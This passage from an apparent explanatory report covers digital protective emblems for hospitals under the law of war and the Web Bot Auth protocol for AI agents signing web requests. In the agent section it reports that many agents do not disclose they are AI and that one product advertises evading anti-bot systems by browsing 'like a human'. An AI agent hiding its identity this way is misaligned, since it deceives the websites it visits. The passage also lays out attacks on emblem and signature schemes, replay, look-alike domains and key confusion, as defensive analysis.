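This is also where an impostor has the most opportunity to deceive. The Boronian army could register one domain that resembles a hospital's and another that resembles a ministry's, commit a key for each and have the false ministry endorse the false hospital. Every check would pass, and the Banksian unit would again get ENDORSED-UNTRUSTED, the second-highest result on the scale, at the cost of two domain names. Only the endorser's name would differ from the genuine case, so the value of an untrusted endorsement depends on how well the verifier can recognise a real ministry's domain. The autonomous agent that Kwik and Wiese describe could probably do this too if it could buy domains, but it could not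 produce an endorsement from a key that Banksia trusts.

### Why there is no central authority

The ICRC does not want a single body to endorse every hospital in the world, even though this would remove much of the difficulty because verifiers would need only one key. In *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, D'Cunha and Vignati, a legal and a technical adviser at the ICRC, point out that the physical emblem has no central control. The competent authority for each user decides when, where and how to display it, based on the security situation, and needs no outside permission. D'Cunha and Vignati want the digital emblem to work the same way.

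A central body would also create practical problems. It would be a single target, because a thief with its key could mark any server on earth as a hospital. Warring states would press it to refuse endorsements to the other side. It would also have to judge what counts as a hospital in territory that two governments claim.

Without it, each verifier has to make those judgments, and Linker offers no definite rule for choosing which keys to trust. Armies could start with the keys of their own state and its allies, but these are the authorities least likely to have endorsed an enemy hospital. Civil wars are harder still because the authority that permits a civilian hospital to use the emblem may be an armed group, as Rodenhäuser and colleagues note, and a government will be reluctant to load a rebel group's key into its software. The most useful endorsements would probably come from neutral states,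 but those states would have to inspect hospitals abroad, and nobody has yet agreed to do so. When the ICRC began the project's current phase in July 2026, it was still undecided who could certify humanitarian bodies, according to La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026).

ADEM also relies on central institutions: the DNS, the companies that issue web certificates and the operators of the certificate logs. A hospital that can't get a certificate, perhaps because of sanctions on its country, could not commit to a root key and would be limited to the SIGNED levels.

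### Which fakes fail, and what the logs can prove

Copying a hospital's emblem onto a military server does not work, because the emblem lists the hospital's address and not the server's. Editing the list invalidates the signature. An old emblem can be replayed only until it expires, and only for the addresses it lists. If a hospital issues an emblem for an army server outside its domain, the authority's endorsement does not cover that emblem.

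Limiting an endorsement to certain domain names does not limit which servers it can cover. Whoever controls `hospital.example` can point a new name under it at any address, including an army server's, and the new name falls within `*.hospital.example`. An authority can prevent this by limiting its endorsement to a range of IP addresses, but it must then issue a new endorsement whenever the hospital moves its servers. Neither type of limit stops a relay through a machine that has a genuine emblem.

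The design also can't stop an authority from lying. Boronia's real ministry could endorse an army unit as a hospital, and verifiers that trust the ministry would get ENDORSED-TRUSTED. But the ministry would leave evidence. Suppose the Banksian unit saves the emblem and the endorsements, and later discovers that the server directed artillery. It can give the files to a court, a neutral state or the press. Anyone can check the signatures, look up the two root keys in the certificate logs and confirm that the ministry's own domain had committed to the key that signed the endorsement. They don't have to trust Banksia, because Banksia could not have made those signatures. A painted cross leaves no comparable evidence, because a photograph of it doesn't show who painted it.

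The logs contain fingerprints of keys, not emblems, so this works only if someone kept a copy of the emblem. The files also don't show what the server was doing, so Banksia would have to prove that another way. Boronia could reply that someone had stolen the ministry's key, or had hijacked its domain and obtained a false certificate, and both do happen. But the ministry could have spotted a false certificate in the logs, and a claim of theft is more believable if the ministry revoked the key before the accusation.

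### A standard for more than the Red Cross

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a more general framework than ADEM. The charter in its *Digital Emblems (diem)* limits the first version to emblems that identify their bearer by a full domain name and that verifiers find through the DNS. It excludes finding emblems through QR codes, Bluetooth and other short-range methods.

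This is narrower than ADEM, which also accepts IP addresses and two more channels. The group may also decide against separate emblem signatures if DNSSEC, the existing security extension for DNS, is sufficient. DNSSEC would prove that the domain's owner had published the emblem, which is closer to ADEM's organisational level than to an endorsement.

*Digital Emblems*, the group's July draft (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), lists what the framework must support. Every emblem must identify the marked asset and its own type, and the rules for each type must specify what a verifier should do on finding one. If a type requires validation, the check must confirm that the issuer made the emblem for that particular asset. If it requires authorisation, the standard must describe how verifiers find the authorities and how stolen keys are handled, for instance through revocation or short-lived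 credentials. The general framework must not depend on internet access.

The draft adds stricter conditions for emblems under the law of war. A state, another party to the conflict or another body competent under international law must authorise the issuer, and no central authority may govern their use. Verifiers must be able to check an emblem without alerting its bearer, and bearers must be able to remove it. Fainchtein and colleagues acknowledge that it would help if these emblems could be discovered outside the DNS, because some protected systems have no domain name.

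The draft lists more than a dozen other possible uses, including civil aircraft, chemical shipments, journalists' equipment, protected wetlands and the stamps on heat-treated wooden pallets. Diplomatic pouches are probably the most interesting. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, customs officers may not stop, delay or inspect them, and smugglers have used diplomatic markings as cover for drugs. An officer can't check whether a pouch is genuine without interfering with it, which the convention forbids. An emblem that the officer could check instantly and at a distance would avoid this.

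The sending country would issue and authorise the pouch's emblem, and the officer's device would verify it. The officer could then sign a record of the time, place and result, so the customs service could later show it had checked the emblem. Fainchtein and colleagues warn that such a record does not prove that nobody opened the pouch, and that proving this would still require tamper-proof seals or a documented chain of custody. A pouch also has no obvious domain name, and because QR codes and radio tags are outside the charter, the first standard won't specify how the officer's device finds the name to look up.

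The signed record belongs to a group of possible extensions called proof of presence, which would provide evidence after an attack on a marked asset. The weakest form shows that an emblem was available and verifiable at the time. A stronger form shows that the attacker fetched the emblem, and the strongest shows that the attacker verified it. Both stronger forms conflict with undetectable validation, so a Red Cross emblem could offer only the weakest, which would let a hospital prove that its attacker could have checked the emblem but not that it did.

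### Emblems for the sensors of weapons

ADEM marks computers on a network, so it can't protect a tent in a field from a missile or drone that chooses its own target with no human watching. In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) propose signs that the weapon's sensors could read. Most of the team works at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg.

The check for a fixed site, such as a hospital, combines several signals. The hospital sends out a radar signal. A weapon that receives it works out its own position by GPS and calculates where the signal came from. It then checks a database for a protected facility registered at that position. If there is one, the weapon sends a radio request to a tag at the hospital, similar to the tags in access cards. If the tag replies, the weapon must break off its attack and leave the area. If the weapon can't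 reach the database, a human could decide.

Requiring several signals makes mistakes and simple fakes less likely, but it also creates more ways for the check to fail. Hinck and colleagues put the range of active tags at a few metres to several kilometres, depending on the surroundings. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and first detects the tag at 300 metres has one second to complete the exchange and turn away. The radio request would also warn an unprotected target that a weapon was approaching, so armies would have a reason to leave it out. A register of positions helps only if someone consults it and acts on the answer, and the paper cites hospitals that attackers struck although the parties had received their coordinates, including the one in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

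For people on the move, the paper instead suggests tagging every hand-held weapon and having autonomous weapons spare anyone without a tag. Hinck and colleagues say this would depend on all nations being willing to take part and would require refitting existing weapons. It also seems unworkable because soldiers could pass as protected people by removing the tags from their rifles, while keeping the tags on would broadcast their positions to the enemy. Under ADEM, protected parties opt in and an authority vouches for them, so soldiers could not pass as protected just by removing a tag.

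### From prototype to treaty

The ICRC began its research in 2020 with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the Centre for Cyber Trust, a joint venture of ETH Zurich and the University of Bonn. For the 2022 report, it also consulted 44 experts from 16 countries, including former cyber operators. Most of them thought the benefits of a digital emblem would outweigh the risks. They wanted one that was cheap, easy to remove and visible early in an operation.

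On 31 October 2024, the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings together the states party to the Geneva Conventions and the Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations, adopted by consensus a resolution on digital technology. It encourages the ICRC to keep consulting on the development and possible use of a digital emblem. The resolution gives the work political support, but no state has committed to recognising an emblem. A few weeks later the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, endorsed the *ICRC Digital Emblem Industry Pledge* to support the project. The pledge calls for a solution that is easy to use, cheap to maintain and suited to the varied equipment in conflict zones.

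The ICRC presented the ADEM prototype on 9 July 2026 at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and opened the project's second phase. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that several national Red Cross societies have tested the prototype and that testing and refinement will take several more years, but it gives no test results. Nobody knows yet what an emblem will cost its users. Stéphane Duguin, who heads the Geneva foundation Protect.ngo, called ADEM a good solution but warned that some organisations may lack the money or skills to adopt it.

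Large technology companies could help with this, since many hospitals rent their systems from them. In *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace*, published for the launch, Microsoft offers to explore how its technology could help organisations display the emblem and defenders recognise it. Most recently, on 2 November 2026, a conference in Wuzhen, China, presented the project as one of its "outstanding cases" of international cooperation online, according to the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026).

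States could bring the digital emblem into the law of war by amending Annex I of Additional Protocol I, which covers identification and which they last revised in 1993. They could also negotiate a fourth additional protocol, as they did with the third for the red crystal, though Swissinfo describes this process as longer and more complex. An amendment would not bind the United States, which is not a party to Protocol I and has some of the most capable cyber forces. The United States could join a new protocol, but that protocol would bind only the states that ratified it.

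Adoption would also strengthen the rules against faking the emblem. Article 38 bans improper use of the emblems and signals provided for in the treaties, which do not yet include a digital one. Until they do, a state that issued a false ADEM emblem could argue that the ban did not apply, though if people died as a result, it might still have committed perfidy. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told Swissinfo that adoption would make the existing rules apply fully, including states' duty to suppress abuse.

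Treaty talks will have to wait for the technical standards. D'Cunha and Vignati write that the ICRC will explore the legal options with states once those standards are final. The IETF group must finish its requirements first, then an architecture and then a protocol. It had planned its final internal review of the requirements for November 2025, but the document was still a draft in July 2026.

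## Checking an emblem unnoticed and tying it to one machine

The Banksian unit that checked a hospital's server in the example above has to check every machine it considers attacking. Many of those will be lawful targets, such as an army depot's server. If the depot's administrators notice the check, they learn that an enemy has found the server and can disconnect it or strengthen its defences. A commander who expects this will order the unit to skip the check, and the emblem will then protect nobody.

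Linker compares the ideal to a Red Cross flag, which a soldier can look at from a distance without anyone at the hospital knowing. The 2024 problem statement called this property covert inspection, and the IETF group now calls it undetectable validation.

If an army could tell when someone checked for an emblem, it could use those checks as an intrusion alarm. Ordinary visitors to a website have no reason to look for an emblem, so most of those who do are probably choosing targets. A request for an emblem would be a much clearer warning than the usual signs of intrusion, which administrators must pick out of much harmless traffic. The army could watch for these requests without having an emblem of its own.

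Fainchtein and colleagues give this misuse as the reason for the requirement, but they allow a design to let some parties notice a check, for instance if the verifier can hide among enough others. The design must then state who can notice, under what conditions and to what extent. Emblems for other purposes may have different requirements. Jensen (2026), in *DIEM Architecture Example*, expects some emblems to require hidden checks, others a record of every check, and many neither.

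### What each route reveals

A verifier can use the DNS to fetch an emblem without contacting the marked server. It normally sends the server's full name to a resolver, a machine that looks up names for many clients, and the resolver queries the name servers responsible for that domain. *DNS Architecture Considerations for Digital Emblems* (Reid, 2026) explains what each party can see. The resolver sees both the client and the name, so the verifier has to trust whoever runs it. The domain's name server sees the name and the resolver's address, but many resolvers also pass on part of the client's address, which can reveal roughly who is asking. Encryption prevents eavesdroppers from reading the queries. A verifier can also use oblivious DNS, which adds a proxy that forwards the query without being able to read it.

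None of this hides the query from the domain's own name server, but that matters little as long as the query looks ordinary. ADEM publishes emblems in TXT records, general-purpose text entries that other programs look up for many reasons. Reid recommends a new record type just for emblems, because TXT records are already crowded. Rosenberg (2026), in *Digital Emblems - Architectural Considerations*, suggests a separate subdomain, such as `_diem.hospital.example.org`. Either would be tidier, but a query for either would have only one likely purpose, so it could alert the depot that someone was checking, even though the verifier would be anonymous. This might be acceptable if browsers and other common programs routinely fetched emblems, since the verifier's query would then be one of many.

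This question is still open in the drafts. Rosenberg disclaims expertise in anonymous DNS queries, and the security section of Linker (2026), *ADEM - Distribution and Discovery over DNS*, contains only the words "TODO Security".

Linker's original problem statement required that verifiers receive emblems without asking for them. *ADEM over UDP* (Linker, 2024) describes a way to do this. A marked server sends its emblem and endorsements in separate network messages whenever anyone tries to connect. It limits how often it sends them, but must send a full set at least every 300 seconds to a visitor who keeps trying. The verifier must wait at least 300 seconds after making contact before treating a server that has sent no emblem as unprotected. The server can't determine whether a visitor wanted the emblem, but it does see an address that made contact, which it would not see with the DNS.

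Direct connection has the same weakness. In *Serving an Authenticated Digital EMblem over TLS*, Linker, Jackson and Basin (2024) proposed delivering the emblem through TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. The January 2026 ADEM specification does not list this channel.

A verifier that contacts a server can still hide in the internet's background traffic. In *An Authentic Digital Emblem*, a student project at ETH Zurich, Meier (2024) recorded the traffic that reached six unannounced servers over 45 days. Excluding outliers, each server received about 790,000 to 1.2 million connections, or at least 17,500 a day. Meier then generated emblem checks that imitated common background traffic and mixed them in. Statistical tests found no significant difference as long as the checks made up no more than about 0.7% of the traffic. On the quietest server, that is about 120 connections a day,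 far more than one verifier should need.

This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because a test that finds no difference doesn't prove that a determined administrator would find none. The tests compared five features, such as the length and size of a connection, but not the sender's address or the time of day. Meier also assumed an adversary with one server, whereas an army could compare many. Background traffic also changes quickly: on four of the servers, replacing 1% of the November traffic with traffic from the following February was enough to produce a significant difference. A disguise that works one month may therefore stand out a few months later.

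### The opposing need for evidence

Undetectable validation conflicts with the two stronger forms of proof of presence, which a hospital could use as evidence after an attack. The three levels of proof in the working group's July draft need different records.

| Level | What the evidence shows | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker could have obtained and verified the emblem at the time | A record of the emblem, but not of who looked at it |
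| 2 | The attacker also accessed the emblem | A record of the access |
| 3 | The attacker also verified the emblem | A record that only the attacker can make |

Level 2 causes the conflict because a verifier can't tell a hospital from a depot until it has checked for an emblem. If hospitals could record every access to an emblem, depots could record every attempt, which would alert them that someone was checking.

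The conflict is less obvious for Level 3, because the attacker could keep the record to itself. The Banksian unit could save the emblem and the result of its check, publish only a fingerprint of the file, and reveal the file after the war, so the hospital would learn nothing at the time. But the unit would presumably reveal only records that helped its case, so hospitals could not count on this evidence.

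Level 1 may be more useful than it sounds. Fainchtein and colleagues write that armed forces are obliged to check whether their targets bear an emblem. A unit that attacked a server with a discoverable emblem must therefore have ignored the emblem, failed to look properly or judged it false, and would have to explain which.

Even Level 1 conflicts with another requirement. An emblem can attract attackers, so under the draft, bearers should be able to remove it and leave no evidence that it was ever there. A permanent public archive of emblems would provide good evidence for Level 1 but make that kind of removal impossible. The draft says that standards with removable emblems should specify when someone may learn of a past emblem. The three levels are recent, as Fainchtein and colleagues gave proof of presence only two sentences in the January version.

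### A genuine emblem on the wrong machine

An attacker has less reason to avoid checking an emblem when the check can't be detected, but the result is useful only if the emblem belongs to the machine under attack. The administrator of a network decides which machine answers at each name or address that an ADEM emblem lists. If the Boronian army runs the network, it can reassign the hospital's address to the depot's server. The verifier then finds a genuine emblem with valid signatures, even though the machine it has reached is the depot's.

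In a relay, the hospital's machine stays where it is and the army routes the depot's traffic through it. Outsiders see only the protected machine, much as several devices behind a home router appear under one address. Secure hardware that never releases its key would stop the army from copying the hospital's emblem to the depot, but it would not stop a relay, because the genuine hardware would still answer checks on the depot's traffic.

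*Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) traces both attacks to the fact that keys, addresses and host names are all labels, and a dishonest administrator can control which machine they seem to describe. Engineers can check whether a piece of secure hardware is really in the machine in front of them, for instance by timing its replies to estimate its distance. But these methods require the verifier to be physically close and the device to cooperate openly, which is unrealistic in a cyber conflict and would reveal the check.

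### Two adversaries and three properties

An Oblivious Digital Token (ODT) is an emblem that secure hardware generates anew for each connection. Liskij and colleagues want it to have three properties. Binding integrity means nobody can produce a token that marks an unprotected device as protected. Verification obliviousness means nobody, including the administrator and the token's issuer, can detect a check. Security preservation means a check leaks no private information about the device, such as its software versions, running programs or secret keys.

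Liskij and colleagues treat both sides of the conflict as adversaries because each has a reason to cheat. The administrator wants to pass off military machines as protected and to find out when an enemy is checking. The verifier wants to obey the law but may also use the check to gather information for an attack. They say that earlier designs, including ADEM, require trust in the administrator. For their own design, they assume that the administrator controls the network and the operating system and can search the device's ordinary memory. A neutral organisation, such as the ICRC, installs the token software in the secure hardware and trusts neither army.

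The design avoids the problem of administrator-assigned labels by using a small program that the verifier already has running on the target. The verifier then only needs to learn whether that program and the token hardware are on the same machine.

### How the hardware makes a witness

Whenever a program on the protected device opens a TLS connection, the secure hardware handles the opening exchange, called the handshake. This gives the hardware and the server a fresh shared secret. The hardware uses the secret to choose a few locations in the program's memory, reads them, and hashes their contents together with a bit that records whether anything interrupted the reading. This hash is the witness. A verifier that runs the server has the same secret, so it can work out the locations and, if it knows its program's memory well enough, predict the witness.

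Suppose the verifier's program is on the depot's server and the army relays its connection through the hospital's hardware. The hardware reads memory on the hospital's machine, which doesn't contain the program. To pass, the army would need a copy of the right memory there, but it doesn't know which locations will be read until the reading starts. To prepare in advance, it would have to copy every program on the depot's server, because it doesn't know which one belongs to the verifier. Liskij and colleagues consider this equivalent to running all of them on the protected machine. Interrupting the hardware to gain time would change the recorded bit and spoil the witness.

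### A test that reveals only match or no match

The hardware and the verifier compare values without revealing them. If the hardware sent the witness, a hostile verifier could test guesses about the device's memory against it without any time limit. Both sides calculate in a mathematical group where raising a number `g` to a power is easy but recovering the exponent is infeasible.

1. The hardware sends a random group element `u`.
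2. The verifier expects the witness to be `w'`. It picks a random number `s` and sends `v = g^s · u^w'`.
3. The hardware holds the real witness `w`. It picks a random number `t` and sends `y = g^t` and `z = v^t · u^(−wt)`.
4. The verifier checks whether `z = y^s`.

Substituting `v` into the third step gives `z = g^(st) · u^((w' − w)t)`. If the witnesses match, the last factor is 1 and `z` equals `y^s`. Otherwise, that factor remains and the check fails.

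A toy example uses multiplication modulo 23 with `g` = 2, `u` = 8, `s` = 4, `t` = 2 and a real witness of 5. A verifier that expects 5 sends `v` = 3 and receives `y` = 4 and `z` = 3. The check succeeds because 4^4 is also 3 modulo 23. A verifier that expects 7 sends `v` = 8 and receives `z` = 6, so the check fails. With numbers of realistic size, a verifier learns from a failed check only that this guess was wrong, and it needs another connection from the device to try another guess.

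### Hiding the test in a web connection

In TLS 1.3, the client and the server each send a random 256-bit number during the handshake. The token hardware uses its number to carry `u`, and the verifier, acting as an ordinary web server, uses its own to carry `v`. Because `s` is random, `v` is equally likely to be any element of the group, whatever witness the verifier expects.

Only some 256-bit strings represent elements of the group, so an administrator who examined the server's numbers could become suspicious. The verifier therefore uses Elligator, a technique developed to get around censorship, to make `v` look like random bits.

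After the handshake, the hardware returns `y` and `z` with a signature that also covers a hash of the connection's key. Including this hash prevents the administrator from substituting a token from another connection. The hardware follows the same steps with ordinary servers because it can't distinguish them from verifiers. The verifier saves the token and does the final comparison offline.

### Cost and evidence

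Liskij and colleagues built a prototype on a laptop with Intel's SGX secure hardware. Across 1,000 runs, a handshake took about 164 ms on average with the token hardware and 20 ms without it. The verifier's server needed less than 1 ms extra. The hardware treats all connections alike, so the device's handshakes take about 144 ms longer whether or not anyone is checking.

The prototype also disrupted connections to servers that use OpenSSL, a common encryption library. It sent the token in a TLS "heartbeat" message, a feature that OpenSSL's maintainers had removed. Liskij and colleagues suggest sending the token as a separate network message instead.

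The evidence for the three properties differs in strength.

| Property | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Binding integrity | Formal proof with Tamarin, a tool that checks security protocols | Assumes that the hardware is sound and that the administrator can copy only a small part of a program's memory |
| Verification obliviousness | Written proof that the verifier's message looks random | Only informal arguments about timing, other side channels and discovery of the verifier's program |
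| Security preservation | Written proof that bounds the chance of learning memory contents | The bound depends on how predictable the memory is and how many locations the hardware reads |

The proof of binding integrity is the strongest, but it relies heavily on an assumption about copying memory. Liskij and colleagues support that assumption with the argument about unknown locations. Their experiments measured speed and did not test attempts to defeat the scheme. For security preservation, they consider a verifier that knows everything in a megabyte of memory except a 256-bit secret key. After a million guesses, its chance of learning at least a quarter of the key is about 2^−59.

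The equality test uses Curve25519, one of the 256-bit elliptic curves whose security Valsorda doubts. If he is right, a verifier could recover the witness from the hardware's reply and test guesses about the memory offline. The message `v` would still look random, because that part of the proof doesn't depend on the curve's strength. Replacing the curve would be hard because `v` must fit in 256 bits, and post-quantum schemes generally need larger messages.

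### Limits of the tokens

The largest practical limit is that the verifier must already be inside the target. The experts the ICRC consulted wanted an emblem that attackers could see early in an operation, and a break-in could itself disrupt fragile hospital equipment. Binding integrity also depends on the verifier's program staying hidden, because an administrator who found it could make it run across both machines. Liskij and colleagues suggest that protected organisations use ADEM alongside the tokens, so that attackers without a program on the device can at least make a preliminary check.

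The scheme also depends on a type of secure hardware from which researchers have extracted secret keys through side channels, such as traces that a calculation leaves elsewhere in the processor. An administrator who obtained the token key could clone the emblem onto a military machine, though this would not help the administrator detect checks. Intel has dropped SGX from newer processors for personal computers but kept it on server chips. Virtual machines in a cloud can't use the scheme, which excludes many hospitals that rent their systems.

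A successful check shows that a device is protected, but a check can also fail on a protected device if someone tampers with the token on its way to the verifier or the verifier wrongly predicts its program's memory. To Liskij and colleagues, it seems impossible to prove that a device has no token. They also leave open how a verifier could later prove that it had checked. A commander who attacks after a failed check may therefore hit a hospital and have no reliable evidence of having tried to avoid it.

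## How AI agents sign their web requests

An ordinary website can openly ask an AI agent to prove which agent it is, because the agent contacts the site. This is easier than checking a protective emblem, which an enemy must be able to do in secret. Suppose an agent run by the company behind `agent.example` visits an online shop at `shop.example` to compare kettles for a customer. The shop may want to admit the agent, slow it down or turn it away. To do any of these, it has to recognise the agent from one visit to the next.

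### Names and addresses

The oldest signal is the User-Agent, a line of text identifying the program that is sent to every website it visits. Websites use these names to decide which programs to allow or block. Amazon, for example, blocked "ChatGPT-User", the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches live information, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). But nobody verifies the text, so a blocked program can return under another name, and a data-harvesting script can use the name ChatGPT-User on sites that allow ChatGPT.

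The User-Agent causes trouble for honest agents too. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that an agent may run on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, and need to identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. Its operator may also want websites to distinguish its traffic from that of ordinary Chromium users. The User-Agent is a single line of text that serves both purposes poorly.

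Some operators publish the IP addresses that their agents use. An address is much harder to fake than a name, because the website's replies go to whoever holds it. But the lists are hard to keep accurate and meaningful. Many agents run on rented cloud machines, whose addresses appear on both the cloud company's list and the operator's, with little to tie them to the operator. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner. An agent that runs on a customer's laptop uses the customer's home connection, so it has no address of its own to list.

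An operator could also agree on a password with each website. That works for a few websites, but 100 agents using 10,000 websites would need a million passwords.

### What 30 agents disclosed

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025.

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI, to users or third parties | 21 |
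| No clear statement on how they access websites, such as whether they obey sites' instructions to crawlers | 16 |
| Stable User-Agent text and address ranges published for verification | 7 |
| Chrome-like User-Agent text, sent from home or local addresses | 6 |
| Cryptographically signed requests | 1 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the one that signed its requests. The figure of 21 covers disclosure to users as well as to websites, and it counts agents without documented disclosure rather than agents observed failing to disclose. Staufer and colleagues used public information and correspondence with developers, only four of whom sent substantive comments. They did not test what the agents transmit, so some of the 21 may identify themselves even though their developers have not documented it.

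The six agents that look like Chrome differ in how deceptive they are. An assistant built into a browser on the customer's own computer uses a home IP address because it runs there. Browser Use is a clearer case of deception, since its makers advertise that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

Since then, the technical standard has advanced more visibly than agents' behaviour. On 1 September 2026, an IETF working group called Web Bot Auth published its first official draft of a signing protocol (Meunier and Major, 2026). That month, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop for its users. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing.

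### A signed request, line by line

Web Bot Auth adds three headers, which are labelled lines at the top of a web request. With the long values shortened, the kettle agent's request might look like this:

```
GET /kettles HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1790000000;expires=1790003600;
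    keyid="pX9v...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Zk3a...:
```

- **`GET` and `Host`** are part of any web request. They ask for the page `/kettles` at `shop.example`.
- **`Signature-Agent`** gives the address where the operator publishes the agent's public keys. The label `sig1` links the three new headers, because a request can carry several signatures.
- **`Signature-Input`** lists what the signature covers, here the website's host name (`@authority`) and the `Signature-Agent` entry. The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970, and this signature is valid for one hour on 21 September 2026. The `keyid` is a fingerprint of the public key, and the `tag` shows that the signature was made for Web Bot Auth and no other purpose.
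- **`Signature`** contains the signature itself.

The agent's software writes the covered items and the settings into a short text and signs that text with its private key. The shop rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If anyone has redirected the request to another host, the rebuilt text differs from the signed one and the check fails.

The shop also needs the public key. It adds a fixed path, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, to the address in `Signature-Agent` and downloads the file there, called the key directory. The shop picks the key that matches the fingerprint, uses it to check the signature and keeps a copy of the directory for later visits. In the draft's sample directory, that copy is valid for 24 hours.

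An attacker who can choose which address the shop's server downloads from could point it to a machine inside the shop's own network, or to a file so large that it ties up the server. Meunier and Major advise verifiers to refuse private addresses and to limit the size and duration of each download.

The agent's lasting identity is the address of its key directory, so its operator can change keys without losing the agent's reputation. The operator adds the new key to the directory before using it and removes the old one after it expires. If someone steals a key, the operator can only delete it from the directory and wait for every website's stored copy to expire. Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only remedy that acts faster, but these only limit how long an attacker can use captured signatures, and a thief who has the key can make new ones.

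If a website cannot reach the directory, it should treat the request as unverified, not invalid, and keep any keys it already holds. Otherwise a brief outage at `agent.example` would cancel the agent's keys everywhere. If the directory loads but no longer lists the key, the website must stop accepting that key.

### Four attackers

An attacker who copies only the User-Agent text has no private key and can't produce a signature. A shop that requires a signature from the kettle agent will reject the attacker, but a shop that still trusts the name alone won't. Such shops will probably be common for some time, since Meunier and Major expect websites to keep using older checks while signatures spread. They can stop the attacker only by no longer giving the name alone any privileges, which is safe once they know that the agent signs all its requests.

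An attacker can replay the signature in the request printed above. It covers the host name but not the page or the type of request, so anyone who captures it can request any page from `shop.example`, or submit forms there, as the recognised agent for the rest of the hour. It doesn't work at other shops. HTTPS hides the signature from eavesdroppers, but an attacker might find it in a leaked server log or capture it with a proxy that decrypts the traffic. The signature alone doesn't log the attacker in to a customer's account, but it may get a scraper past a limit on unknown bots.

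An agent can reduce what a captured signature is worth by covering more of the request.

| Also covered | What a copied signature is then good for |
|---|---|
| `@method` | The same type of request, such as reading a page |
| `@path` | The same page |
| `@query-param` | The same value of a chosen search term |
| `@target-uri` | The same full address, including all search terms |
| `Content-Digest` | The same request body, such as a completed order form |

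The draft recommends the first four but requires none of them, except that every signature must cover either the host name or the full address. Even if a signature covers everything, an attacker can repeat the identical request until the signature expires, and the recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. To stop exact repeats, the shop must demand a nonce, a number that it accepts only once, but the draft leaves this to each website. A large shop's servers would all have to share one instantly updated record of used numbers, so many large shops will presumably settle for short lifetimes. Some of the draft's test signatures last about 100 years so that they don't expire, and Meunier and Major warn readers not to copy those settings.

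The look-alike attacker registers `agents.example`, with an extra "s", publishes a key directory there and signs every request correctly. Every check passes, as with the hospital's look-alike domain. An employee skimming the logs could easily miss the "s", but software that compares the address character by character with a reliable list of known agents will treat the agent as unknown.

A subtler version uses a real company's domain. The protocol lets an agent point to a key file at an address other than the fixed path. If a well-known site allows its members to upload files, a member could publish keys under that site's name. Only the fixed path shows that the domain's owner endorses the keys, so a shop that gives privileges to whole domains should ignore keys from anywhere else.

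The last attack exploits careless programming. The attacker sets up their own address and sends the shop a signed request that truthfully names it. The shop stores the attacker's key under its fingerprint. The attacker then sends a second request, signed with the same key, in which `Signature-Agent` names `https://agent.example`. If the shop looks up the key by its fingerprint without checking which address it came from, it finds the signature valid and records a visit from the kettle agent.

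The attack works against such a shop, and the kettle agent's operator can't detect or prevent it. Changing or removing keys in the operator's directory has no effect because the shop never downloads it. To block the attack, the shop must store each key with the address it came from and accept the key only for that address. The draft requires this, so the attack fails against any verifier that follows the draft.

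### What a valid signature leaves open

Meunier and Major write that a valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at the address signed the covered parts of the message. The shop can tell that a visitor controls the same address as last week's visitor, but not who operates the agent, since anyone can register a domain under any name. The signature also doesn't prove that the agent is benign, since a program that harvests customer reviews can sign its requests correctly too.

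A signature also doesn't show that anyone authorised the request. The customer may never have asked the agent to buy a kettle, and proving whom an agent acts for requires separate credentials. The signature doesn't show that the shop permits the request either. A site could even use the signature to identify agents and serve them hostile content.

The protocol doesn't stop an operator from abandoning a bad reputation by moving to a new address, so a determined operator can evade a block for little more than the price of a new domain name. Signatures are more useful for rewarding well-behaved agents than for blocking bad ones. If the shop gives unknown agents a low request limit and raises it for those that behave well, an agent that misbehaves loses a higher limit that took time to earn.

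Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature is no evidence that the sender is automated, human or evading anything. They are right as long as so few agents sign their requests.

### Who signs so far

OpenAI was the clear early adopter. Staufer and colleagues report that every request from ChatGPT Agent carries a signature that websites can check against OpenAI's published key. The September draft contains some evidence of wider use. It mentions deployments that still send an older form of the `Signature-Agent` header, and it allows websites to accept both forms.

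Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, has put up a demonstration server that uses public example keys. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major works at Google, which suggests that both companies take the protocol seriously, but Major's name on the draft doesn't show that Google's own agents sign their requests.

The protocol lets a proxy in front of a website check signatures for it and pass on the result. This makes adoption much easier for small shops, and it gives the companies that run proxies more influence over which agents get through.

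### Amazon and the Comet browser

Signing is voluntary under Web Bot Auth. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, are in a lawsuit over whether an agent that acts for a user has any duty to identify itself. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop for the user.

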